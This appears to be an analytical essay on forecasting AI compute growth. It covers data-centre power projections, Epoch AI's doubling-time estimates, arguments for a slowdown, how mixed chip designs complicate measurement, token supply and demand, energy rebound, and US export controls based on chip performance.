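This would be a sharp slowdown from 2025, when the world's stock of AI computing tripled. Part of the difference comes from measuring energy used instead of capacity installed. The IEA's satellite tracking shows the capacity of the newest AI sites more than tripling in 18 months, or more than doubling in a year. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose only 50% in 2025, because operators fill new sites with servers gradually and the total also includes older sites, which grow more slowly.

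The difference for 2030 is too large for that to explain. If AI capacity of 30 GW triples along with its electricity use, it will reach 90 GW, not far from the total of more than 100 GW that EPRI and Epoch AI considered plausible. But if computing capacity grew 2.5 times a year until 2030 and efficiency 1.4 times, the world's AI data centres would need:

30 GW × (2.5 ÷ 1.4)^5 = about 540 GW

At 70% average use, they would consume around 3,300 TWh a year, roughly a tenth of the world's electricity in the IEA's projection. SemiAnalysis's forecast lies between these cases and implies well over 200 GW of new data-centre capacity in the United States alone from 2026 to 2030.

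For the next year or two, the growth in chip sales is probably the better guide, because it reflects recent orders and new chips need power soon after they arrive. If that growth continued for five years, the chips would need more power than is available in any major forecast. The IEA's projection allows for power shortages, but it looks conservative if AI companies keep finding ways around them as they have so far.

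### Why one estimate says seven months and another nine

In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. In October it reported that new capacity was doubling every nine months. Both figures are based on the amount of AI computing sold each quarter, although the first headline suggests a measure of the total stock. Emberson describes the basis for the earlier figure in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*.

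The main difference is the period. The January trend started in 2022 and gave growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% range of 2.7–4.1, as *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) reports. It therefore included 2023, when sales grew about sixfold after ChatGPT's release and the arrival of the H100. The October trend started in 2024. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years at 2.5 times gives an average of:

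(6 × 2.5 × 2.5)^(1/3) = 3.3 times a year

The two findings therefore agree. The nine-month figure is better for current forecasts, unless there is reason to expect another jump like the one in 2023.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI notes that the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before a new generation of chips. Nvidia had begun shipping Rubin, but had not counted any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July.

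The total stock grows at a different rate from sales. After very fast growth, older chips make up only a small part of the stock, so a year's sales can triple it even if sales themselves grow more slowly, as happened in 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock will grow about 2.7 times in 2026 and 2.6 times in 2027, getting closer to the growth rate of sales.

Spending provides another check, because the growth rule also works with money in place of power:

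compute growth = spending growth × growth in performance per dollar

Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has been growing about 70% a year. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that the average dollar spent on chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a range of 36–66%. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives growth of about 2.5 times a year, the same as the October finding. This is only a rough check, since capital spending also pays for buildings and Epoch AI derives many of its chip counts from revenue.

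### Slowdown argument 1: longer lead times

In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that growth would slow because each larger project takes longer to complete. Investors do not know how much money a much larger AI system will make. Instead of paying for a thousandfold expansion at once, they are likely to pay for a tenfold one, wait to see what it earns, and then decide on the next. The larger the step, the longer they have to wait:

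| Company's investment in computing | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting GPUs | Almost none |
| $30 million–$1 billion | Buying GPUs | About half a year |
| About $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years |
| About $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

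Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of computing, which was growing 2.2 times a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would push that back to about 2035. The delays add up because each step has to wait for all the earlier ones.

If OpenAI's spending reached $1 trillion in 2035 instead of 2030, its average growth would fall from 2.2 to about 1.5 times a year. With chip performance per dollar improving by 49% a year, the company's computing capacity would still grow, but more slowly, at about 2.3 times a year. This argument applies to all of a company's computing capacity, so training runs could keep growing quickly for another year or two if the company gave them a larger share.

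Epoch AI itself raised several objections. Investors might not have to wait for a finished product if better tests could show earlier what a model would earn. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and some may be able to build as quickly as xAI did in Memphis. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The essay estimates about a year for each tenfold increase, but later compares eight months with a possible four.

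Events since then have mostly gone against the argument. Epoch AI's essay used Meta's Hyperion site, then due in late 2029 or 2030, as an example of a long lead time. Epoch AI now expects the site to have 1.6 GW of IT power in 2028. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW, so a large site need not take longer than an ordinary one.

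Investors have also funded each step before the previous one paid off. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold, faster than the 2.2-fold growth the essay started from. Anthropic's lenders committed tens of billions of dollars to chips and buildings that had yet to earn anything.

However, this tests only the stages up to very large data centres. The longest delays in the table come from new chip factories, and the industry is only now reaching the scale that would need them. The IEA expects the shortage of HBM to last at least until the end of 2027, which is the kind of delay we would expect if the argument is right. The lull in record sites until late 2027 may be another sign of such delays, though one gap in a short series is weak evidence.

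### Slowdown argument 2: less room to take a larger share

OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry partly by using a growing share of the world's chips, which they cannot do forever. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that the two companies together used 15–20% of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025. With Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI included, the share was probably still under half. The rest ran other companies' models, recommendation systems, and models for images, biology and robotics.

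Suppose the two companies have 20% and quadruple their computing every year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

20% × (4 ÷ 3)^2.4 = 40%, and 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^4.8 = 80%

They would double their share in about two and a half years and use 80% of the world's AI computing in under five. If the world total grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with the October finding, they would reach 80% in about three years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the total.

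*AI 2027* depends on the same source of growth. Dean forecast that the leading company's compute would grow by a factor of 3.4 a year, with a factor of 2.25 from more chips in the world multiplying a factor of 1.5 from the company's larger share of them. Dean expected that share to reach 15–20% by the end of 2027, so it would still have most of its room to grow when the forecast ended.

One reply is that demand from these companies could make the whole industry grow faster. Rising revenue gives them the money to order more, and chipmakers and cloud companies can expand to meet the orders. But maintaining growth of 4 times a year for the whole industry would be extremely expensive. With performance per dollar improving by 49%, spending would have to grow:

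4 ÷ 1.49 = 2.7 times a year

At that rate, $1 trillion in 2027 would become $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029, or around 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI notes that this would require an economy already growing much faster because of AI. Forecasts based on past growth would then be of little use in either direction.

The leading companies may also be able to increase their share of chips for longer than the example suggests, but only because their growth would have slowed. Cloud customers, smaller developers and companies that run advertising systems will not give up their chips easily, so the leading companies' share may rise more slowly, at higher rents. GPU rental prices had already risen about 30% in 2026 by the time Epoch AI wrote.

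Computing capacity would keep growing for a time even if spending stayed flat. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year through 2027 and spending then levels off, the world will have nearly 140 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Chips bought in 2028 would add about 125 million more, since each dollar would buy 49% more performance. The total would grow 1.9-fold in 2028 and somewhat less each year after that. Developers could also keep improving their models without more computing. This suggests that growth will slow from around the end of the decade, unless AI companies earn enough to pay for a much larger build-out.

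## How mixed hardware changes the measurement and forecasting of compute

Most of these forecasts use peak speed to convert chips into H100-equivalents. This works well enough when chips have similar memory and links to other chips, because a chip with twice the peak speed then does roughly twice the work. As chip designs diverge, two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents can do very different amounts of work.

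### What peak speed leaves out

Well-tuned training jobs usually reach only 35–50% of their chips' peak speed. Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3.1 405B, and CoreWeave reported more than 50% on Hopper GPUs. An operator that raises utilisation from 20% to 40% doubles its useful computing, but its count of H100-equivalents stays the same. Splitting inference between two kinds of chip can also increase useful computing without changing that count.

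Peak speeds can also refer to different operations. Nvidia's GB300 can perform 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second but about 5 quadrillion 8-bit ones. FuriosaAI designed its RNGD chip around tensor contraction, a more general operation than the matrix multiplication that GPUs speed up. A multiplication gives the same result on either chip, so the difference is mainly in how much data the chip has to fetch for it, although some researchers conclude that an RNGD operation is worth more than a GPU operation.

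Some forecasters track HBM bandwidth as well as arithmetic. Nvidia's Groq chip has no HBM, so it adds nothing to that total. Yet it reads its SRAM at 150 TB a second, almost 19 times the bandwidth of a B200's HBM. Adding the two kinds of bandwidth would also mislead, because each Groq chip holds only 0.5 GB in its SRAM.

Epoch AI's totals mostly leave out SRAM-based chips. They cover five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), which excludes Cerebras. Nvidia's Groq racks create a new problem because Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's shipments largely from revenue. Unless it separates Groq revenue from GPU revenue, it will overcount Nvidia's GPUs.

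### A separate growth model for each design

One alternative is to forecast each type of chip separately. The forecaster identifies what currently limits each type, whether in the chip itself, its manufacture or its use, and then estimates how much output would rise if that limit eased.

| Design | Main limits | What could ease them |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | Low utilisation, and one chip serving both training and inference | Better software, split inference |
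| Groq | Cost and density of SRAM, and the number of chips per model | Denser SRAM, smaller models |
| Cerebras | TSMC's capacity to connect dies across a whole wafer | More of that capacity |

Such a model could predict a jump that a single trend would miss. The chip company d-Matrix, for example, places computing circuits very close to memory to use less energy moving data. If chips like these became common, a forecast based on the power of Nvidia's GPUs would overestimate how much electricity AI needs.

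AI tools could also make specialised chips cheaper to develop. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, has said that adapting the company's library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months, and that one GPU now does it overnight. This is only one step in designing a chip. A shorter design cycle would most help chips that sell in small numbers, because they have fewer sales to cover the cost of development.

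Separate models need data that hardly exists. Two or three generations of a design are too few to show a reliable trend, and its maker may not publish sales or utilisation figures. The forecaster also needs a common unit to add the designs together, which brings back the original problem.

For the next two years, the extra detail may not matter much. Even people who favour separate models accept that GPUs and similar chips will probably dominate until 2028. Nvidia and Google had supplied over 80% of the world's AI computing capacity by the end of 2025, and Nvidia's Groq racks reached full production only in August 2026. But GPUs have changed so much that peak speed is already a poor measure of what they can do.

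### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

In November 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that combines arithmetic speed with memory and communication between chips. The index models how much of a fixed workload each chip can serve and expresses the result in GB300-equivalents. Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on work done by AI agents. The GB300's peak 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times the H100's.

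No single specification explains a gap that large. A GB300 has 3.6 times as much memory as an H100 and 2.4 times the bandwidth. The missing factor is how many chips can share one copy of a model. Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, takes up about 500 GB at 4 bits per weight. The rest of the memory can hold KV caches:

| System | Total memory | Left after the weights | Left per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
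| 8 H100s | 640 GB | 140 GB | 17.5 GB |
| 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | 780 GB | 49 GB |
| 72 GB300s | 20,700 GB | 20,200 GB | 281 GB |

Each GB300 therefore has 16 times as much room for caches as an H100 in an ordinary eight-chip server. If 16 H100s share the model, the ratio falls to about six, but the H100s then have to communicate over the slower network between servers. The same effect appears within one generation. In the index, a GPU in a GB300 rack has about 1.9 times the modelled capacity of one in an eight-chip B300 server, even though both use Blackwell Ultra silicon.

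Measurements also show a very large gap between chips. In the Artificial Analysis test of coding agents, each GB300 supported 57.5 agents and each H200 only 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. That is a factor of 41, even though the H200 has more memory than the H100. Per megawatt, the GB300 supported 61,400 agents and the H200 2,600, a factor of 24. The GB300 results imply only about 940 watts per chip, less than its rated maximum, so an operator can't multiply the per-megawatt figures by a whole site's capacity to estimate how many agents it could support.

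The choice of workload largely determines the index. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that the ratios of arithmetic to memory bandwidth and to memory capacity vary widely between chatbots, agents that operate a computer, and model designs. An H100 would look much better on a small model with short prompts. Even for one workload, capacity depends on how fast each user must be served, as in the benchmark results for single chips.

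An index of chips also misses improvements elsewhere in the system. The storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on one eight-GPU B300 server with 512 active coding sessions, for eight hours in each configuration. Nexithon Technologies reports that adding shared flash storage for old KV caches raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold. The share of successful requests that received their first token within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%. Without the storage, 60% of prefill work repeated earlier calculations. WEKA sells such storage and presumably chose a workload that suits it, but the result shows how much a server's output can change without a change of chips.

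### Inference capacity has grown faster than peak speed

Li combined the index with chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The ratio between the two is about 1.8. If each chip has the same score in both years, hardware accounts for all of that ratio, and any gain from better software would be additional. If the scores include newer software, hardware accounts for less of it. Nexithon Technologies partly credits serving software, but that is its own interpretation.

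Long-run trends offer a way to divide the hardware gain. Epoch AI finds that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips has grown 4.1-fold a year and their arithmetic speed 3.4-fold, so bandwidth has grown 1.2-fold a year relative to arithmetic speed. That would leave a factor of about 1.5 in the hardware gain for larger memories and larger groups of linked chips. This split is approximate because the trends cover a longer period than Li's comparison.

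Very little of the gain can come from mixing different designs. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips accounted for about 40% of the world's peak AI computing speed at the end of 2025. If they did ten times as much agentic work per unit of peak speed as all other chips, they would provide 87% of the world's capacity for such work. This assumption underestimates TPUs, which Google also links in large groups, but the calculation shows how much one change in server design can affect total capacity.

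### Token supply and demand

The growth of inference capacity matters to forecasters because demand for tokens is growing even faster. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compared the two in May. It estimated how many tokens the world's 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6 and gave each user at least 35 tokens a second.

The calculation applies the roofline rule to whole batches. For a GB200 rack serving *B* users, each with 8,000 prompt tokens and 1,000 output tokens:

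time per batch = the larger of 1.5*B* milliseconds (arithmetic) and 869 + 0.5*B* milliseconds (moving data)

Memory is the limit up to about 870 users, and each extra user raises total output. Beyond that, arithmetic becomes the limit, so more users only make everyone's answers slower. With 25,000-token prompts, this happens at about 130 users, because the arithmetic needed for attention grows quickly with context length.

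Epoch AI then added speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens and the large one checks them together. It calibrated the results against 111 benchmark runs, which suggested that real systems achieve about 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak bandwidth. This cut the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

Demand is harder to estimate. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, but most of those are probably prompt tokens. At eight prompt tokens per output token, it would be generating about 130 million output tokens a second. Demand can also be estimated from companies that use AI heavily. Some Apple engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it at one of these rates, together they would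 need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

Epoch AI expects supply to grow 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model, while its measures of demand have been growing about tenfold. The gap therefore closes by a factor of 2.9 each year. The table shows how long supply would last at the two ends of the demand range:

| Prompt length | Supply, output tokens per second | Time until demand catches up, low estimate | Time until demand catches up, high estimate |
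|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 5 months |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.5 billion | 10 months | Already short |

If supply grew 4.6-fold a year, as Li later found, each wait would be about 40% longer. The dates still vary too widely to predict when a shortage will start, but they suggest that compute for long agentic sessions will run short first. Anthropic had already reduced some users' quotas at peak hours.

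The supply estimate leaves out about 60% of the world's computing capacity, including every TPU and Trainium chip. But it also overstates the supply available to users by assuming that all the Blackwell chips serve them, although AI companies need many for research and training. The demand figures mix tokens from small and large models, and as models improve, a small one can often replace a large one. If a shortage develops, Epoch AI expects prices for the largest models to rise and everyday users to switch to smaller ones.

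### What specialised chips add when power is fixed

Suppose an operator can't get more electricity but can buy as many chips as it likes. If specialised chips cut the energy needed for part of its work by a factor of *k*, and that part accounts for a share *s* of the site's energy, then the same total output needs only 1 − *s* + *s*/*k* as much energy as before. The operator can use the rest to do more of everything:

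output gain = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

The last column below converts the gain into months of ordinary growth, using the 2.5-fold yearly growth in chip sales that You found.

| Share of energy affected, *s* | Energy reduction, *k* | Output | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 times | 1.20 times | 2.4 months |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.33 times | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 3 times | 1.50 times | 5.3 months |
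| 50% | 10 times | 1.82 times | 7.8 months |
| 80% | 3 times | 2.14 times | 10 months |

If half the energy goes to work that the new chips can't do, even chips that used no energy would only double output. The share of energy that goes to work the new chips can do therefore matters more than a high efficiency figure for one task.

The share *s* is easy to overestimate, because GPUs account for only 41% of site power in the breakdown given earlier. If specialised chips take on half of the GPUs' work and save energy only in the chips, *s* is about 20%. A threefold reduction in the energy used for that work then adds 16% to output, equal to about two months of growth. Cooling needs would fall too, so the real gain would be somewhat larger.

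The comparison also needs a sensible baseline. In the SPAD simulation of conversations, the power saved by specialised chips would let a power-limited site produce 20% more than it would with ordinary H100s, but only 2% more than with power-capped H100s. The 2% gain equals about eight days of growth.

### A jump is different from faster growth

With a gain of 1.5 times, output reaches every later level about five months sooner, but the rate of growth doesn't change once operators have installed the new chips. If installation takes three years, growth rises from 2.5 to about 2.9 times a year during that period and then falls back. A forecaster who measured growth in the middle of the period and extended it to 2035 would greatly overestimate output.

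Repeating the same improvement yields less each time. With *s* at 50% and *k* at 3, the specialised work accounts for 25% of energy use after the change. Another threefold improvement in those chips would raise output by 20%. Growth can stay higher only if the remaining work also becomes more efficient, or if specialised chips take on more of it.

A small but lasting increase in efficiency growth eventually matters more than a one-off gain. If variety and competition raised annual efficiency growth from 1.4 to 1.5 times across all AI work, output after five years would be 41% higher than it would otherwise have been, and the increase would exceed the one-off gain of 1.5 times before the end of the sixth year. There is little evidence so far that mixed hardware does this. Chip designers have long competed on efficiency, so the existing trend of 40% a year already includes some of the effect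 of competition.

Li's gap between 4.6 and 2.6 probably combines both kinds of change. Memory bandwidth may keep growing faster than arithmetic for years. But the move from groups of eight chips to groups of 72 is a single step, and its effect will fade once most chips in use belong to large groups. Nvidia's or Google's next system could bring another such step, but a forecaster would need to predict that step rather than extrapolate from the 2026 figure.

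### Cheaper output may raise total power use

Efficient chips use less energy per token, but companies may respond by producing many more tokens, which economists call rebound. In the extreme case, total energy use rises. This is known as the Jevons paradox, after the economist who described it for coal in 1865.

The usual explanation is that greater efficiency lowers prices, which increases use, but this effect is weak for AI if the chips save only electricity. Electricity was about 7% of the cost of the 1 GW site described earlier, so cutting energy per token by a third would cut the cost of a token by only 2.3%. Customers would have to respond to that discount by using 50% more tokens before total energy use returned to its old level.

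Rebound is much stronger when power is scarce. An operator with customers waiting will immediately use the saved electricity to run more chips, whatever happens to prices, so the site's power use stays the same and all of the gain becomes extra output. Total power use can rise if the new chips also make tokens so much cheaper to produce that building more sites becomes profitable. For that to happen, the lower price has to increase token use by more than enough to offset the energy saved on each token.

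Recent growth in power use is consistent with strong rebound but does not prove it. OpenAI's power use grew rapidly even as its hardware became more efficient. But its models also became much more capable and it raised a lot of money, so some growth was likely even without the efficiency gains.

Changes in how people use AI give somewhat better evidence. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected 21,024 prices for 3,208 models. For models of the same measured quality, the price of a token fell by about 52% a year over 2025 and 2026. That figure is uncertain because it changes considerably when benchmarks that models may have seen in training are left out. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens, which cancelled the saving. An agent uses about 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request, according to data cited by NVIDIA.

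Buyers have therefore used much of the benefit for longer reasoning and more ambitious tasks. None of these figures measures how much of the extra use lower prices caused. Still, it would be risky for a power forecast to subtract the energy that specialised chips save, because someone may use that energy for something else.

### Export rules based on peak performance

US export controls also rate chips by peak speed. Their main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

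TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bits per number

Under the export rules, a chip's score is its speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes, using whichever format gives the highest result. Multiplying by the number of bits prevents a chip from scoring higher just by using smaller numbers. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, and a GB300 scores about 60,000 in 4-bit arithmetic. The GB300 is therefore 3.8 times an H100 under the export rules, compared with 2.5 times in H100-equivalents and about 25 times on Epoch AI's index for agents.

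Nvidia designed its chips for China around the details of each export rule. The October 2022 controls set thresholds for both peak performance and the speed of a chip's links to other chips, so Nvidia gave the A800 and H800 slower links. A year later the government dropped the link-speed threshold and set its main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, with lower thresholds for dense chips. The H20 has a TPP of only about 2,400 but 4 TB a second of memory bandwidth.

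A chip's peak speed can be a poor predictor of its inference speed. The H20 has 15% of the H800's peak speed, but the per-dollar results and rental prices in Yan and colleagues' reinforcement-learning tests imply that it generated about 95% as many tokens an hour. The export controls still restricted training, where the H800 was far ahead.

The government began to take memory into account in April 2025, when it required licences for the H20 and for chips with similar memory or link bandwidth. A rule of January 2026 set two limits for sales to China. The Commerce Department considers licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and external memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second, and normally refuses more powerful ones. The two chips from the SPAD study help to show how these limits treat specialised designs:

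| Chip | TPP | External memory bandwidth | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4.0 TB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 TB/s | Yes |
| SPAD decode chip (simulated) | 8,600 | 3.35 TB/s | Yes |
| SPAD prefill chip (simulated) | 30,700 | 2.0 TB/s | No |
| Nvidia GB300 | 60,000 | 8.0 TB/s | No |

TPP undervalues the decode chip, as does a count in H100-equivalents. The memory limit covers only external memory, so it can't restrict a Groq chip, whose 150 TB a second of bandwidth comes from SRAM. Extending the limit to all SRAM would not solve the problem, because ordinary GPUs also have very fast on-chip memory. A rule would have to distinguish small working memories from memory that holds a model's weights.

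National totals have the same weakness. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped many countries' chip imports by total TPP, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Under such a cap, a country that wanted to run models could have chosen chips with fast memory and modest peak speed.

Peak speed may also misstate the gap between the United States and China. About 72% of AI computing capacity shipped since 2022 went to the United States and 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The American lead could be even larger for agentic inference, because Nvidia can't normally sell its 72-GPU racks to China. But Huawei links hundreds of its chips in one system,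 which would narrow the difference.

The rules could change again soon. *Nvidia's Huang concedes chips reached China, on the record* (Linford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 US lawmakers were pushing to write chip restrictions into the annual defence bill. A threshold fixed in law would be harder to revise than an agency's rule when a new type of chip appears.

Regulators could rate chips by their output on standard AI tasks instead, which would be closer to what they want to control. But output depends on software, so a chip could pass the test when it is sold and exceed the limit after an update. Output also depends on how many chips the buyer links together. Peak speed and memory bandwidth are easier to check before export. A workable compromise would be to keep the limits on speed and bandwidth, and regularly test chips on real workloads to find designs whose performance those measures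 understate.
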